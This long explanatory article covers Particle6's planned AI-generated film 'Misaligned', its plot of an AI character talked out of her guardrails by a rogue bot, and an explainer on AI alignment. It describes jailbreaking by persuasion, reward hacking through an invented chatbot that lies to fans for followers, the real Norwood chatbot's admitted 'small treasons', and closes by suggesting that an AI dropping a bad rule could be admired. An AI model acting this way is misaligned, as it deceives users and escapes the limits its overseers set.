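# The Tilly Norwood film Misaligned: its story and its use of AI alignment language

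## The studio, the AI character and the film announcement

*Misaligned* is a feature-length comedy-drama in development at Particle6, a production studio in London. The studio announced the film on Monday 6 July 2026, with Tilly Norwood in the lead. Norwood is a photorealistic young woman whom the studio's staff create with AI software and promote as an "AI actress". Particle6 owns the character, which is similar to a brand mascot, and anyone can chat with it through the studio's website. In the film, Norwood plays a separate character, an AI being called Tilly, who drops her guardrails (the limits that developers place on an AI system's behaviour) when a rogue bot persuades her to.

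A generative AI model is a program that produces new text, pictures, sound or video from statistical patterns in its training data. This data is a very large collection of examples, such as books, web pages, photographs, recordings and films, nearly all made by people. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals, and respect the limits, that the people responsible for it intend. "Misaligned" describes a system in which that effort has failed. The press noticed the allusion at once. CP24's *AI actress Tilly Norwood to star in feature film* (2026), a wire story on the Toronto news site, explains the film's title as a reference to the struggle to bring AI into line with human values and goals. IBM's *AI actor Tilly Norwood is getting a feature film* (2026), a company newsletter item, calls the reference "rather on-the-nose".

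### Van der Velden, Particle6 and Xicoia

Eline van der Velden, the founder and chief executive of Particle6, worked in comedy and acting before AI. She was born in Curaçao in the mid-1980s, moved to Britain at fourteen to study drama and musical theatre, and took a master's in physics at Imperial College London in 2008. She acted in Dutch television series and created Miss Holland, a comic character who mocked beauty standards and got a BBC Three series in 2018. She founded Particle6 in the mid-2010s, a decade before the Norwood character appeared.

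She draws on both parts of that history when she explains why she made Norwood. At the Zurich Film Festival in September 2026, she said she had built the character "as a physicist actress" to close a communication gap between the technology and entertainment industries. According to The A.V. Club's *AI bot Tilly Norwood would love to work with Tom Holland*, she said the alternative would have been "a boring white paper". On Norwood's website, Particle6 has the character introduce itself in the first person. The site gives the same explanation and calls Norwood an "awareness project".

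Norwood is only part of Particle6's business. CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film* quotes the company describing itself as an "AI-first and AI-hybrid" developer of films and television. At the time of the announcement it had a team of more than thirty. The trade magazine Televisual describes them as a mix of film and television makers, actors, other creatives and technologists whom the studio had retrained to work with AI, and also mentions entry-level placements. The studio takes outside commissions too. In November 2025 van der Velden announced *Streets of the Past*, a Dutch documentary series for the History Channel that would use AI to recreate historical scenes. By September 2026 she was claiming eightfold growth, without a stated baseline, and four departments. The A.V. Club reports that she listed these as advertising, co-productions, original commissions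 and consultancy. The consultancy brings AI methods into other companies' productions, which gives the studio a commercial reason to make a feature that shows those methods working.

Xicoia handles the group's characters. Van der Velden set it up in February 2025 as the AI division of Particle6 and later presented it as a talent studio for digital stars. Some news reports credit Norwood to Xicoia and others to Particle6. The difference matters little in practice, since van der Velden leads the work under both names and Norwood's website displays both logos. *Misaligned* is a Particle6 production.

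### Norwood's launch and the dispute over agents

Norwood reached the public in stages during 2025, first through an Instagram account with modelling shots, selfies and scenes from films that did not exist. On 30 July the studio released *AI Commissioner*, a comedy sketch with a cast of AI-generated characters, including Norwood. The team made it with ten AI tools and used ChatGPT to write the script. Reviewers disliked it, especially the stiff dialogue and odd mouth movements. In July, Van der Velden said she wanted Norwood to become the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman. According to CBS News, her team went through about 2,000 versions of the character before showing one to the public.

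Norwood drew wide attention in late September 2025, when van der Velden launched Xicoia at the Zurich Summit, an industry conference attached to the city's film festival, and said there that several talent agencies were thinking of representing the character. The trade site Deadline put the claim in a headline. Well-known actors called for a boycott of any agency that signed Norwood, and actors' unions in the United States, Britain and Canada condemned the character. The agencies Gersh and WME said they would not represent it. Van der Velden replied that Norwood was a creative work and not a replacement for a human being.

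Part of the dispute was about wording, and it has continued with the film. In *Love it or loathe it, the movie ‘Misaligned’ is provoking debate*, an article from Northeastern University's own news service, Brian Ball, a philosopher at Northeastern University London, says "actor" is probably a misnomer because actors are people and Norwood is not. The studio's terms "stars in" and "plays" are convenient but awkward for the same reason, since they describe a team of people generating pictures and sound of a character they designed.

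Despite the publicity, no one but the character's owner cast Norwood in a feature film. In November 2025 van der Velden spoke of creating forty more characters for a universe around Norwood, and in March 2026 the studio released a music video, *Take the Lead*, with a notice crediting eighteen "real humans". CP24 pointed out in July that no one had cast Norwood in a film since the launch the previous autumn.

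### The announcement of July 2026

The studio probably announced the film on Monday 6 July. CBS News and CP24 both reported that day that the announcement was made on Monday. Stein (2026) gives the same day in *AI-Generated Tilly Norwood to Make History in Feature Film Debut ‘Misaligned’*, an article for the entertainment site TheWrap based on the company's news release. Northeastern University dates the announcement to Sunday 5 July.

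*Misaligned* is Particle6's first full-length AI feature and Norwood's first lead role in a major production. The studio planned a "hybrid" production, which TVBEurope's *Particle6 plans first full-length artificial intelligence feature film* explains as directors, writers and editors working alongside AI specialists. Particle6 still had to recruit much of the crew and planned to hire from the wider industry, providing AI training and mentorship on the job, according to Drop Media's *Particle 6 begins development on AI feature film Misaligned* (2026).

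"Hybrid" describes who will work on the film and does not necessarily mean that anyone will be filmed. CP24 reports that the studio is producing the film entirely with AI, "with a hand from" human writers, technicians and actors. Lottie Webb, a producer at Particle6, told Northeastern University that every frame is generated rather than shot on a set, as it would be in a conventional production. In the same article, Jason Donati, an animator who teaches at the university, goes further and describes a method that uses no humans on screen and no voice actors. That is hard to reconcile with CP24's mention of human actors. Perhaps performers will guide the generated images without appearing in them, but the studio's published statements don't make this clear.

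Before the announcement, the team spent months experimenting with Norwood in AI-generated test scenes. According to Televisual, they wanted to find out whether AI methods could support high-end narrative film, whether current tools could produce scripted drama that moves an audience, and whether Norwood could carry a story as its lead. Van der Velden's answer to the first question was yes, "but only with substantial amounts of human craft, skill, judgement and time". The studio judged its own tests, and the announcement contains no measure of success apart from the decision to go ahead. Major Hollywood directors, costume designers and composers were among the professionals who approached Particle6 during the tests, according to the announcement, but none are named.

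Van der Velden's answer is a more modest pitch than the company's from the year before. In September 2025 the company claimed that using Norwood could cut production costs by 90 per cent. By July 2026 van der Velden was stressing how much skilled labour the method needs, and presenting that as the point. Both statements can be true if the savings on sets, locations and performers outweigh the cost of the extra hours of computer work. The studio has not published a budget that would show whether they do.

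In July, the studio had settled only the film's title, lead character, genre, premise and general way of working. Televisual reports that the film was in "early development", with the studio still attaching key collaborators. Development is the stage at which a producer assembles a script, a team and the money, and many projects never get past it. The announcement named no director, screenwriter, financier or cast besides Norwood, and gave no budget. A spokesperson told AFP, in a story carried by CP24, that it was too early to discuss a release date or whether the film would go to cinemas or streaming.

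Michelle Waldron, a publicist for Particle6, told Northeastern University that production should take about a year. This is the only figure given for timing, and the studio has not said when production will start. If it had started on the day of the announcement, the film would be finished around the middle of 2027, but the studio still has to hire a crew, so it will probably be later.

### The project since July

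There was little news of *Misaligned* in the autumn. A copy of Norwood's website stored on 24 September 2026 lists the film under "in development", with a single still. The page, which Particle6 maintains, also lists a short film, *Architectrix*, as in development. The finished items are the music video and an "audition tape", along with some keynote appearances at events.

A day later the studio announced a different feature, *Storm Dogs*, a family adventure about five dogs who bring a lost two-year-old home through a storm. Taylor (2026), in *Tilly Norwood Creators Team With ‘Lion King’ Director Rob Minkoff*, reported from the official release that Rob Minkoff, who co-directed Disney's *The Lion King*, is to be its creative lead. GeekTyrant's *STORM DOGS Film Project Teams THE LION KING Director Rob Minkoff*, which draws on Deadline, reports only that Minkoff is in advanced discussions.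 It also gives 2027 as the planned production year and mentions *Misaligned* only as a film that Particle6 is currently developing.

*Storm Dogs* has a well-known filmmaker and a production year, while *Misaligned*, announced eleven weeks earlier, had neither. Their "hybrid" methods are also quite different. The studio intends to film the human roles in *Storm Dogs* conventionally, and GeekTyrant describes a process that transfers an actor's expressions, physical manner and timing to the animated animals and the child, so that performers control what the characters do. Particle6 has made no comparable statement about Norwood's performance in *Misaligned*. It is also no longer certain that *Misaligned* will be the studio's first feature to reach an audience, since *Storm Dogs* could be released first.

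The latest mention of the film comes from Norwood's chatbot. In *AI actress Tilly Norwood hints that she can tell lies*, published in the magazine Fortune on 27 November, Edwards (2026) described an encounter with the chatbot at the Web Summit technology conference in Lisbon. The chatbot said it was making its feature debut in *Misaligned*, a coming-of-age story, and was looking for a love interest, though only another performer's "digital twin". Its replies are not reliable news about production or casting, because a language model generated them from a long written description of the character. Edwards noted that it also produced confident gibberish in the same conversation. No director, further cast, budget or release date appears to have become public by the end of November 2026.

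## The story as the studio has published it

Almost everything known about the plot of *Misaligned* comes from a four-sentence synopsis in the studio's press release. The original release does not appear to be online, but many outlets quoted from it. ABC News' *AI-generated 'actress' Tilly Norwood making feature film debut in 'Misaligned'* (2026) has the fullest quotation. The release also included remarks by van der Velden on the film's themes, and one of the producers later spoke about the main character. The film was in early development when the studio wrote the synopsis, so the finished story could be quite different.

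### Tilly and the Tillyverse

The film takes place in the Tillyverse, a "surreal digital world located somewhere up in the Cloud". In ordinary use, the cloud means computing that people reach over the internet instead of running it on their own machines. The programs and files are on computers in large buildings called data centres, and companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google own these computers and rent them out. The studio turns the metaphor of the cloud into a place where an AI character can live.

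This setting suits the way the studio works. Viewers see strange light or an odd mouth movement as a mistake in a realistic drama, but they may accept it as part of the design in a surreal digital world. The synopsis also has no human characters, so Norwood may not need to share scenes with human actors, which Van der Velden seems to prefer. According to the Dutch news report *AI-actrice Tilly Norwood krijgt 'veel aanbiedingen'* (Nieuws.nl, 2026), she told Deadline in September that the studio had refused every offer for Norwood to appear in a traditional film, because that was not what she had made the character for.

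Tilly is an AI being who has no physical body and was never a child. She lacks any "lived experience of her own" and knows life only through what other people have been through. Northeastern University compares this with real AI models, which also draw on a collective record of human life. The studio calls the film a coming-of-age story, although Tilly has no childhood to leave behind, which is presumably one of the film's jokes.

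The description also resembles a well-known criticism of Norwood. In 2025 SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, said that the character has "no life experience to draw from, no emotion" (quoted in Mouriquand's Euronews article *AI screen nightmares*). At the start of the film Tilly has neither, but she gains emotions over the course of the plot. Van der Velden said of the film that "art will most definitely be imitating life", which suggests that the parallel is deliberate.

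### The bot from the dark web

The trouble starts when a "seductive rogue bot from the dark web" talks Tilly out of her guardrails. A bot is a program that carries out tasks automatically, such as posting messages or holding conversations. The dark web is a part of the internet that search engines cannot reach and that people can visit only with special software. Most use the Tor Browser, which sends their traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers, making both the visitor and the site hard to trace. Criminals use the dark web to sell drugs and stolen data, but journalists and people living under censorship use it too. Its sites run on ordinary servers, and hiding a program's server does not make the program more dangerous.

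The dark web serves as the story's bad part of town. Before the bot has done anything, the audience knows that it comes from outside Tilly's world and that nobody supervises it. The word "rogue", popularly used for an AI system that acts outside what it was authorised to do, reinforces this impression. People often picture the dark web as the bottom layer of the internet, so the two settings also give the film something like a heaven and an underworld.

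The bot persuades Tilly to give up her guardrails, rather than hacking or reprogramming her. Developers know of several other ways real models lose their safeguards, but persuasion is the obvious choice for a drama because it needs two characters and a conversation, and it leaves Tilly partly responsible for what follows.

The studio has published nothing that describes a love story in *Misaligned*. "Seductive" can refer to sexual attraction, but it can also describe an idea or an offer, and the "desires" Tilly develops are just as vague. In the synopsis, the bot succeeds when she drops her guardrails, with no mention of her falling in love. "Seduction" is a fair word for what the bot does, even if the film has no romance. The studio calls the film a "comedy-drama" and a "coming-of-age story", and neither label implies a couple. Norwood's chatbot did mention a love interest to Edwards in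 November, but its improvised replies are poor evidence about the script. First love is so common in coming-of-age films that the writers may well add a romance.

### Desire, fame and shame

Once the guardrails are gone, Tilly starts to develop "desires, impulses and ambitions of her own". The synopsis uses "of her own" twice, first for the experience she lacks and then for the wishes she gains. Read literally, it has the bot talk her into both dropping her limits and starting to want things. It is unclear whether the guardrails had been suppressing desires she already had, which would make this a film about self-discovery, or whether the bot put them there, which would make it a film about manipulation.

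Her fame then grows: "The more terrifyingly human she becomes, the more famous she gets". The studio has not said whether she is famous among people or among other AI beings in the Tillyverse. Her rise is probably modelled on Norwood's own career. In BNN Bloomberg's *Creator defends AI ‘actor’ Tilly Norwood after feature film backlash* (2026), a Reuters story, van der Velden said she had made Norwood to be a talking point and was glad that it entertained people, whether they reacted positively or negatively.

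Norwood, however, attracts attention largely because it looks and sounds human. ISPR's *AI “actress” Tilly Norwood to lead new movie* (2026), a collection of press coverage from a society that studies how people respond to media, excerpts Taffy Brodesser-Akner's profile of Norwood for the New York Times Magazine. Brodesser-Akner interviewed Norwood over a laptop in a London club and found it hard to keep in mind that she was talking to a computer. In the film, Tilly presumably looks and sounds human from the beginning, but her motives change. An audience cannot see motives directly, so the script will have to show them through what she does.

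In the last sentence of the synopsis, Tilly begins to feel shame because her "very being" rests on the whole of humanity. The studio introduces her shame with the word "significantly", and the reason given for it alludes to the dispute over AI companies' use of performers' work as training data without permission or payment. The events follow nearly the same order as the story of Eden, in which a tempter talks an innocent pair into breaking a rule and shame follows. But unlike Adam and Eve, who are ashamed after something they did themselves, Tilly is ashamed of how she came to exist, which was somebody else's decision. The studio mentions no shame about dropping the guardrails or anything she does afterwards.

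### How the press retold the plot

Few readers saw the whole synopsis. ABC News probably printed the original wording, because several outlets share its phrases and IBM, which took the text from Deadline, quotes the "terrifyingly human" sentence in the same form. Other outlets cut or rewrote the synopsis, including IBC, the news site of a broadcasting trade fair, and Resident (2026), a lifestyle magazine whose article reads much like promotion.

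| Version | The bot | Guardrails | How Tilly changes | Fame | Shame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News | Seductive, from the dark web | Yes | "terrifyingly human" | Yes | Yes |
| IBM | Rogue | Yes | "terrifyingly human" | Yes | Yes |
| Televisual | Seductive, from the dark web | Yes | "more human" | Yes | Yes |
| Resident | Rogue, from the dark web | "built-in" | "increasingly human" | No | An "ethical burden" |
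| ISPR, reprinting Variety | Seductive, from the dark web | Yes | "more human" | No | No |
| IBC | Seductive, from the dark web | Yes | Gains desires and ambitions | No | No |
| Drop Media | Rogue, from the dark web | No | Gains human characteristics | No | No |

Televisual's version has the smallest changes, but they all soften the text. It omits "terrifyingly" and the promise of "existential AI chaos". Tilly now lacks experience of her own "but" has access to everyone else's, which sounds more like an advantage than having access "only" to other people's. The published text doesn't show whether the magazine made these edits or the studio supplied a milder version.

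The longer cuts change the story more. IBC and Variety describe an AI that breaks free and acquires wishes, but they leave out her fame and her eventual shame. Drop Media omits the persuasion and says Tilly becomes more human after "encountering" a rogue AI. It also omits the guardrails, so a reader would struggle to see why the film is called *Misaligned*. TVBEurope leaves out the plot and covers only the production. Routine editing is enough to explain these cuts, since trade journalists shorten press releases every day and their readers care more about crews and methods than about story.

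Resident also described the guardrails as "built-in" and changed Tilly's shame to an ethical burden, which, unlike shame, she could carry without feeling anything. "Built-in" is most likely the magazine's own word, because it is missing from the versions that quote the release. It implies that Tilly's makers put the limits there from the start.

### Tilly's character and the films she resembles

Lottie Webb, the Particle6 producer, told Northeastern University that Tilly has some core traits, which evolve as she moves through different contexts. This qualifies the description of the heroine as a blank being who has only other people's memories. But the university's article uses "Tilly" for both the film's character and Norwood, so Webb may have been describing the studio's character in general.

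She also said the main challenge was continuity, making Tilly feel like the same "person" from one scene to the next. That is harder than usual in a story about a changing personality. If the software produces a slightly different face or voice, viewers could mistake the change for a plot turn, or grow used to such shifts and miss a real plot turn. Webb said human editors decide the comic timing, down to whether a pause should last half a second longer.

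Katya Poltorak, the article's reporter, writes that the bot lures Tilly into a quest of self-exploration that leaves Tilly with deep misgivings about her identity, or her lack of one. Poltorak adds that this unease starts to look like the beginnings of a self. This account fits van der Velden's statement that the film is partly about identity and performance, but the synopsis contains no such quest, and Poltorak does not say where she learned of it.

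She also compares the film to "Pinocchio with pink lip gloss and a ring light". The comparison fits the first half of the plot well. In Disney's 1940 film, a puppet comes to life, and a pair of swindlers talk him into skipping school for a stage career, which starts as a success. But Pinocchio becomes a real boy as a reward for learning to behave, while Tilly becomes more human by dropping the rules. Poltorak also calls the film a ghost-in-the-machine story. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined that phrase in 1949 to mock the idea that the mind is a separate thing inside the body, and writers of popular fiction have since used it for a mind that appears inside a machine.

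Jason Donati, the animator at Northeastern, called the plot a "pretty standard Hollywood fish-out-of-water kind of trope". Such stories usually move a character to an unfamiliar place and get their comedy from the resulting mistakes. Nothing in the synopsis takes Tilly out of the Tillyverse, so the unfamiliar thing would have to be human feeling. Donati also said that films have often questioned existence but that giving those questions to an AI bot is original. This is hard to accept as a claim about plots, because the artificial humans of *Blade Runner* (1982) and the robot boy of *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001) ask such questions. But human actors played those parts, and *Misaligned* is new in that software also generates the performer.

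### The Tillyverse before the film

The name "Tillyverse" predates the film and first referred to a business plan. On 2 March 2026 Xicoia announced that it had hired Mark Whelan, a former Amazon Prime Video executive, as head of strategy and operations, and that it would launch the Tillyverse later that year. Prensario's *Xicoia Appoints Former Amazon Executive Mark Whelan as Head of Strategy* (2026), which carries most of the announcement, describes the Tillyverse as a constantly evolving digital universe in which Norwood and other AI characters would "live, collaborate and build careers".

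Whelan had written and directed comedy sketches before he worked on social media strategy at Amazon, and the new job combined the two. Van der Velden said he would help shape Norwood's humour, daily life and career choices, and how the character deals with fans on different platforms. He would also develop more AI characters for the group and, as Gizmodo's *The AI ‘Actress’ Tilly Norwood Is Getting a Whole ‘Tillyverse’* noted, oversee characters that other companies commission. In March, the Tillyverse was therefore something between a social media serial and a catalogue of characters for hire.

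Mouriquand disliked the plan but explained that it might appeal to producers because an AI performer does not age, needs no salary and can be made to do whatever they want. The plot of *Misaligned* can be read as a comic version of what those producers would fear, in which the compliant character stops obeying and becomes a bigger star as a result.

The link between the Tillyverse and an acting role also dates from March. The studio presented that month's music video as a prelude to an "official AI acting debut" within a cloud-based Tillyverse, according to *AI Performer Tilly Norwood Releases 'Take the Lead' Video With Pro‑AI Message*, a summary on the news aggregator Particle.news. A few days after the video came out, van der Velden told TheWrap that Norwood was working with Hollywood directors on multiple projects and that the public would see something in "a few months". She did not say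 whether she meant features, shorts or experiments. *Misaligned* followed in July and may be one of those projects, but the announcement did not name a director.

Since then the name has referred to both a line of business and a fictional place. The studio has not explained how the two are related, such as whether the other AI characters will appear in the film or whether the rogue bot is one of them. A feature film would be a natural way to introduce characters that the company wants to use elsewhere and rent out later.

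### What the studio has not revealed

The synopsis describes the guardrails only as Tilly's. It mentions no developer, owner or company, so the reader can't tell who set the limits, what they forbid or whether they were reasonable. If the guardrails stop Tilly from hurting people, the bot is a villain, but many viewers will take the bot's side if the limits only keep her pleasant and obedient for her owner's benefit. The script may include a maker, as Pinocchio has Geppetto, and a satirical portrait of van der Velden herself would suit a film she describes as "self-aware".

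The bot's aims are also unclear. "Seductive" describes its manner and "rogue" its lack of supervision, but neither word indicates a motive. It might want an ally, a share of Tilly's fame or companionship. A criminal might also be running it from the dark web, in which case it would not be rogue, because it would be doing what its owner wanted.

The studio has not said whether Tilly harms anyone. "Terrifyingly" implies somebody is frightened, and van der Velden has said the film deals with "our very human fears around AI", but the synopsis has no victim or crime. The file name of the still at the top of Stein's article contains the words "dark side". If the studio chose that name, the film may have a more sinister Tilly, but an editor at the website could have written it.

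The synopsis stops while Tilly's shame is still developing. She could take her guardrails back, give up her fame, try to repay the people she is built on, or learn to live with what she is, as the heroes of coming-of-age stories often do. Van der Velden has called Norwood a brand and a future global superstar, and Particle6 will want to keep using her face after the film. That commercial interest makes it rather unlikely that the film ends with someone deleting Tilly or with Tilly doing something unforgivable.

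## What "misaligned" means in AI research and whether the plot fits

Trade reporters mostly did not discuss the film's title. *Tilly Norwood to Lead New Movie ‘Misaligned’* (Ritman, 2026), published in Variety, quoted van der Velden at length but did not explain the word. The wire story that CP24 carried connected the title with AI alignment, as did three commentators, who each interpreted it differently.

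In a parenthesis in its Think newsletter of 10 July 2026, IBM called the film's title "on-the-nose" and joked about breaking its own rule against describing AI in human terms. The item briefly summarizes the plot, then discusses the technology needed for such a film. IBM did not say whether the plot fits the term or comment on how the studio markets the film.

Technology consultant Shelly Palmer called the title "a bit ironic" in a blog post of 7 July that mainly argues for letting the film be made. He explained "misaligned" as the AI-safety term for "a model that departs from its intended goals" and added that "the plot is exactly that".

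The philosopher Brian Ball connected the title with the "alignment problem". Northeastern University paraphrases him as describing a potentially catastrophic result of the unintended consequences of an AI's actions, though the wording may be the reporter's. This account concerns an AI's effects on the world, while Palmer's concerns the goals the system pursues. The two don't always coincide, because an AI system can depart from its goals without doing damage, and one with the right goals can cause a disaster through a simple programming error.

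Particle6 does not appear to have explained the title. In Televisual's *Particle6 announces feature starring AI character*, Van der Velden talks about identity, performance and people's fears of AI but does not mention alignment. The producer and the publicist who spoke to Northeastern University did not explain it either. Particle6 lists the film on Norwood's website without a description.

It is still hard to doubt that the title refers to AI alignment, since the synopsis also mentions "guardrails" and a "rogue" bot. The title may also refer to the communication gap between the technology and entertainment industries, which van der Velden says she made Norwood to close. This is only a guess, and nobody at the studio has suggested it.

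### What alignment means

Jonker and Gomstyn (2024) define alignment as "the process of encoding human values and goals into AI models" in *What is AI alignment?*, an explainer for IBM. They also say that alignment should prevent outputs that do not match the "creators' goals and original intent". These two standards usually agree. When a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a weapon, for example, it does what both its developer and most other people want. But if a developer wants something that most people would condemn, a system that faithfully carries it out meets only the second standard.

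In 2018, the researcher Paul Christiano proposed a narrow definition that many of his colleagues have adopted: an AI is aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. Under this definition, calling an AI aligned requires saying with whom. The definition also concerns a system's aims rather than its skill, so an aligned assistant can still make mistakes and a misaligned one can be very competent.

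A goal, in this sense, is a result that a system keeps steering towards even when circumstances change, whether or not it consciously wants that result. A chess program has the goal of checkmate because it finds new routes to checkmate whatever its opponent does. One strange output is therefore weak evidence of misalignment, much weaker than a pattern of outputs that all push towards the same unintended result.

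### Two ways to get the wrong goal

Developers train a modern AI system on something they can measure, usually a score, because they cannot simply write "be good company" or "drive safely" into it. A training program adjusts the system over many rounds until it scores well. But the score may be a poor stand-in for what the developers want, or the system may learn something other than what the score rewards. Researchers call the first problem outer misalignment and the second inner misalignment, terms that come from a 2019 paper on learned goals by Evan Hubinger and colleagues.

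The standard illustration of outer misalignment is an AI system that OpenAI trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game where players also earn points by hitting targets along the course. The designers wanted the system to win the race, but they rewarded it for points. According to Jonker and Gomstyn, it found a lagoon where it could hit targets over and over, and it never won. Jonker and Gomstyn also cite the Berkeley researchers Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who compare the problem to the story of King Midas, whose food turned to gold because he had asked for everything he touched to do so.

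Inner misalignment is harder to see because the system can still score well. In a 2022 study, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a system on a game in which it had to reach a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the system often ran past it to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward during training as getting the coin.

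An invented example closer to the film shows both problems. Suppose a studio runs a chatbot character called Juno. The studio wants Juno to attract followers but forbids it from ever claiming to have feelings. Fans often ask whether Juno missed them. Juno gains 20 new followers per 1,000 conversations when it jokes that it is only software, and 50 when it says it missed them terribly.

The studio trains Juno with a reward of one point for each new follower. The rule about feelings is in Juno's written instructions but doesn't affect the score, so training gradually makes the false replies more common. The studio notices and subtracts a small penalty for every conversation in which Juno claims a feeling. The table shows the total score for 1,000 conversations.

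| Reward | Juno jokes that it is software | Juno claims it missed the fan |
|---|---|---|
| One point per follower, no penalty | 20 | 50 |
| Penalty of 0.01 points per conversation | 20 | 40 |
| Penalty of 0.1 points per conversation | 20 | −50 |

With the small penalty, Juno still scores higher by lying. The false replies earn 30 extra points per 1,000 conversations, so the penalty has to be more than 0.03 points each time before honesty scores higher. Until then, Juno has an outer misalignment problem, because the studio asked for honesty but rewarded lying.

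With the larger penalty, the score now matches what the studio wants. But suppose that every conversation in the training data is in English. "Never claim feelings" and "never claim feelings in English" would then earn identical scores, so training could not favour the right one. If Juno has learned the narrower rule, which would be a case of inner misalignment, it will tell Spanish-speaking fans after its release that it missed them. The studio's formula would give those conversations −50 points per 1,000, assuming Spanish speakers respond as English speakers do, but the formula is no longer applied once training is over.

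The studio can fix a bad score by changing the formula, but fixing a badly learned goal takes more varied training and tests in new situations. The two problems are harder to separate in practice. One could fairly argue that a studio with Spanish-speaking fans specified the task badly when it trained Juno only in English, and researchers disagree about how to classify such cases.

### Misuse, malfunction and manipulation

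AI systems also do harm for reasons that have little to do with their goals. A 2025 Google DeepMind paper on the risks of advanced AI treats misuse, misalignment and mistakes as separate problems because each needs a different solution.

Misuse means that a person has the harmful aim. If a swindler asks Juno for love letters and sends them to lonely people under a false name, Juno is helping a user who is committing a crime. The categories can overlap. If the studio trained Juno to refuse such requests and Juno writes the letters anyway, the swindler has misused Juno, and Juno has also failed to keep to a limit.

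In a malfunction, the system fails at the task without pursuing anything else. Edwards reports, for example, that when the real Norwood chatbot was told at Web Summit that another journalist had come to interview it, it offered "a very good read of a person in their grave". The reply served no identifiable purpose, intended or otherwise, so "misaligned" would be the wrong word for it.

Manipulation also comes from outside, but here the outsider tries to change how the system behaves. A fan might spend an hour persuading Juno that its rule about feelings is cruel to lonely people, until Juno gives in and declares its love. Users do this to real chatbots, and it is usually called jailbreaking. The fan supplies the aim, and a weakness in Juno lets the fan succeed. Of the three, manipulation most resembles the plot of *Misaligned*, where a bot talks Tilly out of her guardrails.

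### Testing Palmer's claim against the plot

The plot is "exactly" a case of misalignment in Palmer's sense only if Tilly had intended goals and departed from them. In the usual research sense, the departure should also come from Tilly herself and not merely from the bot. Palmer did not state this condition, but without it, misalignment would be hard to tell apart from manipulation.

The synopsis doesn't state Tilly's intended goals. She has guardrails, so presumably somebody wanted her to stay within certain limits, but a limit is different from a goal. Jonker and Gomstyn give the example of a self-driving car whose main goal is to get from one place to another as fast as possible, with guardrails to stop it from hitting people on the way. If Tilly's makers built her to become a star, which is what van der Velden hopes for Norwood, then she achieves her intended goal in the film and breaks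 only the limits attached to it.

This is a problem with Palmer's wording more than with his point. Most people would call the car misaligned if it ran over a pedestrian but still reached its destination on time. A definition that includes intended limits as well as intended goals covers both the car and Tilly.

The evidence that Tilly departs from what her makers intended is stronger. In the wording published by Televisual, the bot persuades her to "abandon" her guardrails, and she develops "desires, impulses and ambitions of her own". Of these three, an ambition is closest to a goal in the researchers' sense, because it organises what a person does over a long period. An impulse can pass in a moment, and someone can have a desire for years without acting on it. The synopsis doesn't specify any of Tilly's ambitions, though. Fame is the obvious candidate, but she could also become famous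 without seeking it.

The synopsis leaves open where her new wishes come from, so it is unclear whether the departure is her own. If she had these wishes all along, her makers failed to give her the goals they intended, and the guardrails hid this until somebody removed them. That would be a fair dramatic version of inner misalignment, which the bot only exposed. If the bot gave her the wishes, her makers may have trained her well, and the cause of the trouble is manipulation.

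Even then, "misaligned" could be the right word for what Tilly becomes, because a system that pursues unintended goals is misaligned whatever the cause. Palmer is probably right about her condition, but the published plot doesn't support any diagnosis of what caused it. Outer and inner misalignment describe what went wrong in training, and the synopsis contains nothing about how Tilly's makers trained her.

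The rogue bot may fit the title better than Tilly does. It works without supervision from the start, and nobody is known to have talked it into anything. But if a criminal is running the bot, it is aligned with the criminal, and the story is about misuse.

### An AI persuaded by an outsider

The difference between being fooled and being won over helps explain Tilly's case. A bank clerk who hands over money because a caller has convincingly impersonated the manager still wants to serve the bank and will be horrified to learn the truth. A clerk who listens to a gang's offer, decides that the bank deserves to lose the money, and opens the safe has also acted on an outsider's words, but no longer wants to serve the bank.

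The same test can separate manipulation from misalignment in an AI system. If the system would go back to its limits after learning everything the outsider had hidden, it was fooled about the facts, but if it would carry on, it has acquired a different goal.

Tilly looks more like the second clerk. The bot "convinces" her, there is no lie in any version of the synopsis, and her ambitions become her own. Her later shame is about being built on the whole of humanity, and there is no sign that she wants her guardrails back. This reading could easily change if the bot turns out to have deceived her in the script.

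Some definitions make the distinction less important. Jonker and Gomstyn list robustness, which includes resistance to attacks, as one of four key principles of alignment, along with interpretability, controllability and ethicality. By that standard, a system that any persuasive user can talk out of its limits was never properly aligned, even if it behaved perfectly until then. This is a reasonable standard for developers, who know that strangers will try to manipulate their systems. It also makes "misaligned" a very broad word, covering both a well-meaning system with poor defences and one with hostile goals.

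While the bot is persuading Tilly, her behaviour appears to be aligned with its wishes. Once she has ambitions of her own, she may be no more useful to the bot than to her makers.

### An AI whose disobedience pays

Tilly becomes more famous as she changes, and famous characters usually make money for their owners. If she has an owner, that owner might be delighted. This could make her seem aligned, since the owner would be getting what they want.

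The Juno example shows what is wrong with this. Suppose the studio discovers that Juno has been telling fans it missed them, sees that followers are arriving at two and a half times the old rate, and quietly drops the rule. Juno is now doing what the studio wants, but in the weeks before it was not, and the studio was lucky to like the result. Approving the behaviour afterward does not change that. The studio also has less reason to trust Juno to follow its next rule, because Juno broke the last one as soon as doing so would gain followers.

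Juno lies to the fans both before and after the studio changes its mind, so their position stays the same. Jonker and Gomstyn make a similar point about social media. Companies train recommendation systems to maximise engagement (clicks, comments and viewing time), so the systems rank attention-grabbing political misinformation highly. Jonker and Gomstyn call this result misaligned with users' interests and with values such as truthfulness. It may still suit the company that sells advertising next to the posts.

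Norwood raises the same question on a small scale. The chatbot told Edwards that it had been practising "very small treasons", such as giving answers nobody had approved, which sounded like a confession of misalignment. But van der Velden said that the character's prompt, the text that sets out how it should behave, includes a fondness for little lies, and that Norwood "behaves as we intended". If so, the treasons are part of the character and Norwood is aligned with its maker. A listener who believes one of the lies could still object that the maker intended Norwood to lie.

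Tilly could therefore be aligned with an owner who likes fame but misaligned with the people who wrote her guardrails. Whether she is aligned with her audience depends on whether she deceives them. All three could be true in the same scene, and the owner and the people who wrote the guardrails might even work for the same company.

### An AI whose limits were wrong

Guardrails can also be bad. Suppose Tilly's makers had forbidden her to tell anyone that she learned from the work of real performers. If she dropped that guardrail and told the truth, she would go against her makers' intentions, and many viewers would think better of her for it.

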